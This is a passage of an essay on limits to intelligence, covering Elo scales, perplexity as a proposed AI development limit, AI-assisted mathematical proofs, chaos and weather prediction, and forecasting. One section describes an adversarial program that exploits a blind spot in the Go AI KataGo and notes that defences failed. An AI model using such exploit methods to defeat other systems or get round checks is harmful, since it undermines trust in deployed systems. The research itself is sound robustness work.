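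Ord notes that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. If a program started level with the human champion and gained 100 points a year, its odds of beating the champion would be ten to one after four years.

| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds in the program's favour | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
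| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress is steady in the second column, exponential in the third, and nearly stops by the end of the fourth. Whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns can therefore depend on the scale used. A percentage must eventually level off because it cannot exceed 100.

The right scale depends on what the player needs. Someone who has to win one game against the human champion gains almost nothing from further improvement after the eighth year. Someone whose opponent also has a strong program is in the situation shown near the top of the table, where another 400 points would decide most games. The fourth column levels off because the human champion already loses almost every game, so it isn't evidence of a ceiling on playing strength.

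### Superhuman programs with amateur weaknesses

An Elo rating also treats skill as a single quantity, which can hide serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It beat KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of games. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo seemed to rate the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

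The attacking program was otherwise poor at Go. Amateurs could beat it easily, it could beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat the world's best professionals. No set of ratings can represent a circle like this. Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same trick.

A perfect player would have no such weakness, so these results do not lower the ceiling in Go. They show that a machine can be far better than people on average and still lose in unusual situations, even after practising millions of games under fixed rules. People who faced a superhuman strategist in real life could look for similar weaknesses. But the researchers found this one by training against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats, and a real adversary might not let its opponents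 practise against such a copy.

### Predicting the next word

Language models begin their training by learning to predict text. They read in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to each token that might come next. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains how to score these predictions. If a model gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its surprisal was −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of ¼ costs 2 bits, and one the model was sure of costs nothing. Over a text of T tokens, the average is

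L = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

and the perplexity is 2^L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. L is also the number of bits per token that the model would need to store the text without loss, so better prediction means better compression.

Perplexity has a floor above 1, because writers often could have continued in several ways. The average surprisal splits into two parts,

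L = H + D

where H is the entropy of the text, which no predictor can remove, and D is the penalty for the model's own errors. Claude Shannon estimated H for English in 1951 by asking people to guess a text letter by letter, and arrived at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Choosing at random among 26 letters and a space would cost 4.75.

It is hard to tell how close language models are to the floor. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a curve to the losses of several hundred models. They put the floor at 1.69 on a scale of natural logarithms, about 0.25 below the loss of their own model, Chinchilla. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve in 2024, they got a floor of about 1.82. The difference between the two estimates is about half the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues found between Chinchilla and the floor.

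The floor may also depend on who is predicting. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into digits that look random, but anyone able to work out the seed could predict them all. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Wilson, 2026) therefore treats such digits as unpredictable only for observers with limited computing power. Text contains many milder cases. Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, scientists can read an experiment's result from their instruments and report it, but a perfect predictor of their paper would have to work out the result beforehand.

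People are bad at predicting the next token in a text. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues compared them with machines in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022). In one experiment people guessed the next token, and in another they judged how likely different candidates were, which let the researchers estimate a human perplexity. People did worse than even quite small models, including the smallest version of GPT-3, on both tests. The participants had little practice, and tokens are unfamiliar to people used to reading words. Still, the participants were fluent readers and the models that beat them could barely hold a sensible conversation, which shows that a system can be superhuman at predicting text while being far worse than people at using it.

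### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies restrain AI development by agreeing on limits, based partly on perplexity, and crossing each one only when they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

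Pachocki published the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models since 2022. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 while AI went from being unreliable at school mathematics to solving problems that experts had failed to solve.

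A small change in perplexity can accompany a large change in ability because most words in a text are easy to predict. Suppose one word in a thousand-word proof reveals the central idea. A model that raises its probability for that word from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 reduces its loss on the word by about 9 bits, but this lowers its average loss over the proof by less than 0.01 bits per word. As a model approaches the lowest possible perplexity, more of its remaining error may come from such words. Models could therefore be close to that limit without being close to the greatest possible ability.

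Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the published figure fell by about 0.02 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.16 a year since then, seven times as fast. OpenAI took the measurements on a small sample of its own computer code. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions this possibility but doubts it.

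According to the same post, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was much more capable. The gains in capability came from later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

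Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. He called the measure an excellent research tool but argued that it would make a poor limit on its own, because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, a company could manipulate it, and a cap would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which is hard to make safe. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the manipulation problem with a model that gives the letter Z zero probability. It would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They support the proposal anyway, as one measure among several.

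Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue if models stopped getting better at predicting text. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a constant perplexity has risen about half as fast as overall ability (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on text prediction could at most halve the speed of progress.

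*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also rewards confidence. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 55% on each of ten yes-or-no questions picks correctly every time, with an average loss of 0.86 bits. A model that gives the right answer 99% on nine of the questions and 30% on the tenth gets one wrong, but it has the better perplexity because its average loss is only 0.19 bits.

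Perplexity is also hard to use for limits "relative to people". People already predict text worse than small models from 2020, so no perplexity value marks the human level. One could still choose a value at which models have become dangerous, but only by observing what models can do, and nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which value.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics tests machines on problems that people had tried hard to solve. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the most famous of them in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is

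ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

for s greater than 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from a known and uninteresting set, every value of s for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be, and a standard formula for how many primes there are below x is never wrong by much more than √x. As Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, mathematicians tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years, with a prize of $1 million on offer in recent decades.

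On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found together with Anthropic's model Claude. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. On the day of the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

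Until that Friday, nobody could have told whether the Riemann hypothesis had no proof or whether people had just failed to find one. Generations of experts had been stuck because of their own limits rather than a limit of the subject, though the two can look alike. The case is less clear as a contest between machine and human, because Alpöge worked with Claude, and Narayanan and Kapoor could count it as a success for a person with a powerful tool.

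The proof that VP and VNP are different concerns another kind of limit. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 100 rows, each formula has about 10^158 terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes around a million steps. According to the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications.

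Proving this requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and researchers had few techniques for doing so. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in the field so far. A lack of ideas probably held researchers back more than a lack of effort. Two companies' systems both produced proofs, so a single lucky search is unlikely to explain the success.

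These results rule out a ceiling in mathematics at the level that people had reached by themselves, but they do not show that machines can solve any mathematical problem. P versus NP, a better-known relative of the VP question, was still open in early December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (2026). The public is also much more likely to hear about solved problems than about failed attempts.

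### Whether speed explains it all

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute machines' lead in chess to speed, which they think rarely matters elsewhere. They therefore expect AI to "blow past" people in relatively few real-world tasks.

Much of machines' advantage in games comes from how fast they can search through possible moves. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off, so that it chose each move without looking ahead. Its rating dropped from 5,185 to 3,055, which is still professional level and near the rating of the version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional.

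The program that calculates fastest does not always win. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against the program Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. It was better at judging which positions were worth examining. Speed helped it acquire that judgement, because it learned from millions of games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish fewer than 200,000. Speed can therefore improve judgement by allowing more practice, which could matter even in tasks without time pressure.

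Mathematics is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Nobody needs fast reactions to prove a theorem, and people had more than 150 years to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the proof was a feat of speed, since a person writing 100 lines a day would need more than 460 years to write 17 million lines. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the result as unreadable to humans. But if speed explains the result, it matters more widely than they allow, even in a field that had seemed to reward slow, deep thought. Otherwise, machines have some other advantage. Either way, their list of exceptions gets longer, and it becomes harder to be confident that a given task is not on it.

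Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument elsewhere in their essay, where they compare chess with driving. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours of self-play, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because each mistake on a real road could kill someone. Mathematics is like chess because an attempted proof uses only computing time, and Lean accepts it only if it is correct.

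A reliable check makes even a poor guesser powerful. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

and the checker picks out the one that works. A company with 5,000 possible strategies has no such checker. It must choose one before finding out which of them would have worked, so producing more candidates helps only as far as it can judge them.

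The same check also provides the training signal for reinforcement learning. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on rewards that a computer can verify, and that without them performance may level off even with unlimited computing power. If so, machines could far exceed people in mathematics and programming but be only about as good as a competent person at diplomacy. That would be a limit of current training methods rather than of intelligence, and a better method might remove it.

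Poker shows that chance and hidden cards don't by themselves keep machines at the human level. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won an average of about one seventh of the standard forced bet per hand. Luck affects poker results so much that it took 20 days of play to establish this advantage. Libratus could practise against itself under known rules, and the chips provided an exact score. A political party that tries a new election strategy gets one result, years later, and cannot replay the campaign to learn whether the strategy or luck decided it.

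## Chaos and the horizon of prediction

Unlike a chess program, which has the exact position of every piece, a planner in the physical world has to start from measurements, and every measurement contains some error. Often the error stays small. Someone who misjudges a train's speed by 1% will misjudge its journey time by about 1%. But in a chaotic system, tiny initial errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts out almost perfect can soon become worthless. Chaos could therefore impose a ceiling on every mind, because reasoning cannot recover details that left no trace in the measurements.

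### How fast errors grow

Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a chaotic system with a small error δ. After a time t, the error has grown to about

δ × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

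T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it slowly. Each halving of the starting error adds the same amount, ln 2/λ, which is the time an error takes to double. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give this as a central reason to expect diminishing returns to intelligence in chaotic systems.

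The growth rate λ varies enormously between systems. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would take 100 million years to reach 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses centuries ahead even though the solar system is chaotic. Whether chaos matters to a plan depends on how long the plan is compared with the horizon.

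### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, works through a case with a very short prediction horizon. Three discs stand in a triangle at the top of a pinball table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The ball moves at a constant speed without friction and bounces perfectly. The player tries to keep it among the discs for as long as possible.

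Suppose the ball heads for a point a distance b to one side of a disc's centre. It hits the disc where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ. If the aim is off by a small amount db, the angle is off by

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so this error changes its direction by 2dθ. The ball then travels at least a distance L to the next disc, where its position is off by at least

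2L × dθ = (2L/R) × db / cos θ

Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

AI Impacts starts with an error of 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5^12, or about 244 million, so it grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the next disc might miss it completely.

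The horizon formula gives the same answer when time is counted in bounces, λ is ln 5 (about 1.61), and Δ is 2 cm.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 0.1 picometres | 16.2 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it but extends the prediction by only about four bounces. A machine that could place the ball to within an atom's width would be a million times more precise than a person who could place it to within a tenth of a millimetre, but it could predict fewer than nine additional bounces.

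AI Impacts considers the last row impossible because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. This step is doubtful for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle alone would allow an error as small as about 10^−17 metres, although the jostling of atoms in the ball and discs would prevent anyone from aiming nearly that precisely. But the argument is still strong, because even an error that small would add only ten bounces, so the answer depends little on where exactly the limit of measurement lies.

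### Why weather forecasts fade after about two weeks

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made chaos famous in 1963 with a set of three simple equations. In a system like that, a forecaster could extend the prediction horizon as far as desired by measuring more precisely, but the precision required grows exponentially with the horizon. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere's horizon has a fixed limit that no improvement in measurement could overcome.

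The reason is that the atmosphere moves on many scales at once, and small motions change faster than large ones. A thundercloud can form within an hour, while a storm system the size of a continent takes days to develop. Errors in the small motions grow quickly and then spread to larger ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half their size, and that each earlier step, at half the size again, takes 63% as long, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. An error that starts at the tiniest scale then takes

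5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

to reach the largest. Measuring ever finer details adds more terms to the sum, but they shrink so fast that the total never passes 13.5. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger kind of unpredictability.

Simulations based on the laws of physics support a limit of roughly this length. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran a physics-based model with starting errors ranging from today's level down to a thousandth of it. At first, reducing the errors extended the horizon steadily, as the formula predicts. But below about a tenth of today's level, smaller errors grew faster at the start, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will tolerate. Other physics-based experiments have put the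 limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

### What AI has added to weather forecasting

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they now outperform physics-based models on most measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), widely regarded as the world's best forecasting centre, began issuing AI forecasts routinely in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based system for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the improvement gives up to an extra day of notice. The AI system also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to underestimate their strength and works on a coarser grid. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough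 in forecasting cyclones* (2026) also reports that the company's model can give an extra day of warning.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that forecast a range of possible outcomes, and found that AI beat ECMWF's physics-based system on record-breaking heat in every region and at every lead time examined. Several earlier studies had suggested that AI fails when the weather breaks records, because such events are absent from its training data. The paper attributes those findings to comparisons of single forecasts that aimed at different quantities. *Beyond the record* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for most weather variables. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds AI forecasts more informative in most settings, even when it compares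 single forecasts, because it uses a fairer score.

A completely new forecasting method, trained on decades of global data, has added only a day to a horizon of about ten days, though an extra day of warning can save many lives. One would expect such a small gain if forecasters were already fairly close to a ceiling, but the new models also start from much the same observations as the old ones and so have the same starting errors.

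The success of AI weather models is also a reason to be cautious about declaring things impossible. One earlier estimate was that learning to forecast the weather from past records alone would take 10^30 years of data, but the new models needed about 40. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this surprising success to the coarseness of the training data, which leaves out small, fast motions. The models learn how these motions affect large weather systems on average, so they avoid the rapidly growing errors that come from tracking each one.

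Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of a network given everything. They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI weather model. The version that moves forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version that moves an hour at a time. A forecaster can therefore sometimes do better by ignoring detail, and an estimate of what prediction requires may be far too pessimistic if it assumes the forecaster must track everything.

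### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They tested whether GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, could forecast much further ahead if given better starting conditions. For each of 732 starting times, two per day in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process many times, gradually extending the period of weather they fitted to 14 days.

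At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average and 77% less in the worst case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts met a common standard of practical skill for 27.5 days and still resembled the real weather to a statistically significant degree at 33 days. The adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in such estimates of the atmosphere.

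Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing their starting conditions required knowing the weather they were supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such conditions in advance.

A simple chaotic rule shows that a model can fit past data perfectly and still not help predict what comes next. The rule starts with a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, it deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left, which doubles any error. If a leading 0 stands for heads and a leading 1 for tails, every record of 30 coin tosses has a starting number that reproduces it. But finding that number requires the record, and the number doesn't help predict the thirty-first toss.

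GraphCast is much less flexible than this rule. Vonich and Hakim could adjust only about 1.6% as many values as they were trying to match over 32 days. On average, their changes strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which fits known weaknesses in the data, so some of the improvement probably came from correcting real errors. To find out how much, they gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Differences in the inputs the two models accept explain some of the gap, but many of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

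A follow-up from November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthens that suspicion. Vonich and Hakim fitted a small correction to GraphCast itself and left the starting conditions unchanged. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions. If either change can produce the same improvement, the improvement can't show whether the model or the starting conditions were wrong. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only when these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. On their measure of large-scale pressure patterns, the benefit to GraphCast from the starting conditions fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their month-long fits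 are evidence of a longer natural limit, because they cannot separate real correction from overfitting.

Another difficulty in using AI models to test the limit is that they may not show correctly how very small errors grow. Selz and Craig gave six of them tiny starting errors, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as though better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others seemed to have a limit, but it came from numerical noise in the calculations, and for two of the models the noise disappeared on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) finds that four recent models also reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors poorly. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this may not be a fault, because small errors may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists believe. Selz and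 Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question, which seems the safer judgement for now because the AI models learned from data with errors about a thousand times larger than the smallest ones in the test.

### What chaos proves about superintelligence

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces at work, and could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that no real mind could come close, because in a chaotic system approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. They conclude that some skills have provable ceilings, which would limit even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power. They accept that many other tasks leave ample room to outperform people.

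Their conclusion is sound for tasks that consist of predicting a chaotic system in detail, but it becomes harder to apply as systems get messier. Heninger and Johnson note that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable to any mind. But they say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether its chaos amplifies tiny disturbances enough to affect decisions.

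AI Impacts goes further in the pinball essay, claiming that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics reject this claim because planning and predicting are different tasks. If it were true in general, much of what people already do would be impossible. Farmers cannot predict next month's rain, but they store water, insure their crops and plant varieties that survive dry spells.

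### How planners get around chaos

Expert pinball players show what is wrong with the claim. As AI Impacts itself explains, they avoid the parts of the table where the ball bounces chaotically. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp worth many points, and wait for the ramp to return it to the flippers. Each catch wipes out the errors that have built up. Nobody can predict the ball for more than about 12 bounces among the discs, but the experts' scores hardly depend on doing so. AI Impacts calls the result a pretty boring game and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

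A planner who has to enter a chaotic region may still be able to correct errors before they grow. Imagine a player who can nudge the ball after every bounce, using a camera accurate to 0.1 mm. The error grows to about 0.5 mm by the next disc, the player corrects it, and it never gets much larger. Without the nudges, the ball would be out of control after three or four bounces. With them, it could stay among the discs indefinitely. The player needs to predict only as far as the next correction. (How far correction can rescue a long plan with many different steps is a separate matter.)

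Fast reactions can make up for a short prediction horizon. Most people can balance a broom upright on one hand, but not a pencil, because the pencil falls before they can react. A machine with a fast camera and motor can balance both. In such tasks, AI could far exceed people without predicting any further ahead than they do.

Chaos can help a planner, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers redirected a satellite that had been studying the solar wind. They used small engine burns to line up five passes by the Moon, where a slight change of approach causes a large change of course. The satellite flew past a comet in 1985. A much more direct change of course would have needed far more fuel than the satellite carried.

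Controlling a chaotic system by pushing it also has limits. The effects of a push grow at the same rate as a measurement error, so nobody can foresee what a push much smaller than the error will do. If the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another flap could prevent one, but no one could work out which. Von Neumann hoped that people would learn to control the weather with small, well-placed interventions, but they still cannot. The engineers succeeded because they knew the satellite's position precisely, had good models of gravity and could make further corrections on the way. A planner also needs some means of acting on the system, and these can be limited, as in pinball, where the flippers are only at the bottom of the table.

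Where a planner can neither avoid chaos nor control it, forecasting averages may be enough. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental AI system that forecasts up to six weeks ahead, although most of the information about the atmosphere's starting state is gone after about two. The system relies on large, slow patterns in the atmosphere. On 29 November 2026, it forecast that the week of Christmas would be about 1 °C warmer than normal in most of Europe. Such a forecast only shifts the odds and is little help in predicting any particular day, but an energy company could still use it to decide how much gas to store. The system can also forecast one important tropical weather pattern about eight days further ahead than ECMWF's physics-based system, so there was still room to improve on existing methods at this range.

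Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably, or depend on which of several patterns the system settles into. A planner who relied on past averages in such a system could be badly wrong without knowing it.

### Which plans depend on chaotic details

Chaos makes a plan unreliable if its success depends on one particular event beyond the prediction horizon and the planner can't wait, intervene or prepare for more than one outcome. An outdoor wedding on a fixed date next summer is one example, unless the couple hire a tent. Another is any scheme that needs a storm to strike a particular harbour on a particular day next year, and a superintelligence could not make such a scheme reliable.

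Most large projects do not have this form. Dam builders need to know how often floods of each size occur, but not the date of the next one. Molecules in a test tube collide chaotically, but a chemist designing a drug needs to know only the average behaviour of trillions of them. Writing software and proving theorems involve hardly any chaos. For work like this, the pinball argument gives no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level, though other limits may apply. Plans that depend on what people will do are harder to classify, because nobody knows how much of the uncertainty about social events comes from chaos.

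Many real plans mix predictable and chaotic parts. The Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944 required a low tide soon after dawn and, for the airborne troops, moonlight. Astronomers could calculate both years ahead, which let the planners identify a few suitable days, but nobody could predict the weather that far in advance. General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, set the date for 5 June, postponed it by a day because of a storm, and went ahead when forecasters saw a brief improvement coming. Modern methods might have given him a week's notice of that improvement, and perfect ones perhaps two. If he had waited about two weeks for the next suitable tides, the landings would have coincided with one of the worst June storms in the Channel for decades. No forecaster, however intelligent, could have reliably predicted that storm when he first set the date in May.

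## Forecasting human affairs

Meteorologists can use the laws of physics to estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable. Nobody has such laws for elections or wars, so researchers have to collect forecasts and compare them with what happened. Such comparisons can test Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They added that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other percentages.

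The evidence at the time supported their view, since professional forecasters easily beat the best AI systems. By late 2026 the two performed about equally well, and the dispute was now about what would happen next.

### The lowest possible Brier score

Researchers usually grade forecasts of yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of questions, f is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

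Suppose that the best possible use of the available information gives an event a probability of q. A forecaster who says f can then expect a score of

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (f − q)² measures the forecaster's own error, and it is zero when f equals q. The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast. Its average over all the questions is the irreducible error, which is the lowest possible expected score.

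If all that anyone can learn about a large set of events is that each is 70% likely, the floor is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, not much better than guessing. A forecaster with better information might be able to divide the same events into a group that are 95% likely and a group that are 5% likely. About 72% of the events would have to be in the likelier group, since 70% still happen overall. The floor would then be 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for both groups, more than three quarters lower than before, even though the events are the same.

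The floor therefore depends on what the forecaster can find out. People could be close to the floor for someone who reads the newspapers and still be far above the floor for someone who reads every local newspaper in the world. Good calibration does not show that a forecaster is near the floor either, because a forecaster who says 70% about every event in the example is just as well calibrated as the one who can tell the two groups apart.

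### What made some people better forecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent the next two decades collecting political forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average the experts did only a little better than chance, and simple statistical rules beat them.

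Later results were more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence agency ran a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of thousands of volunteers. After each year they picked out the best 2%, called them superforecasters and had them work in small groups. If the superforecasters had merely been lucky, their results would have slipped back towards the average the following year, but their results improved.

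Ville Satopää and colleagues later used the tournament's data in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) to find out why some forecasts were more accurate. They separated the use of real information from bias (a consistent lean in one direction) and noise (random variation in judgement). Reducing noise mattered consistently, whether the improvement came from training, teamwork or picking talented people. This gives machines an initial advantage, because a computer can easily answer the same question many times and average the answers. But averaging can only remove noise, so a forecaster who has none left needs better information or a better understanding of it to improve further.

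Combining information can improve a forecast a great deal. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and three people each have a separate clue that would justify a forecast of 70%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the clues are independent, someone who has all three should put the odds at (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The average of the three people's forecasts is still 70%. Partly for this reason, pushing a crowd's average closer to 0 or 100% often improved it, Tetlock's team found. A machine that had read all three people's sources could combine the clues directly.

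### Why individual lives are so hard to predict

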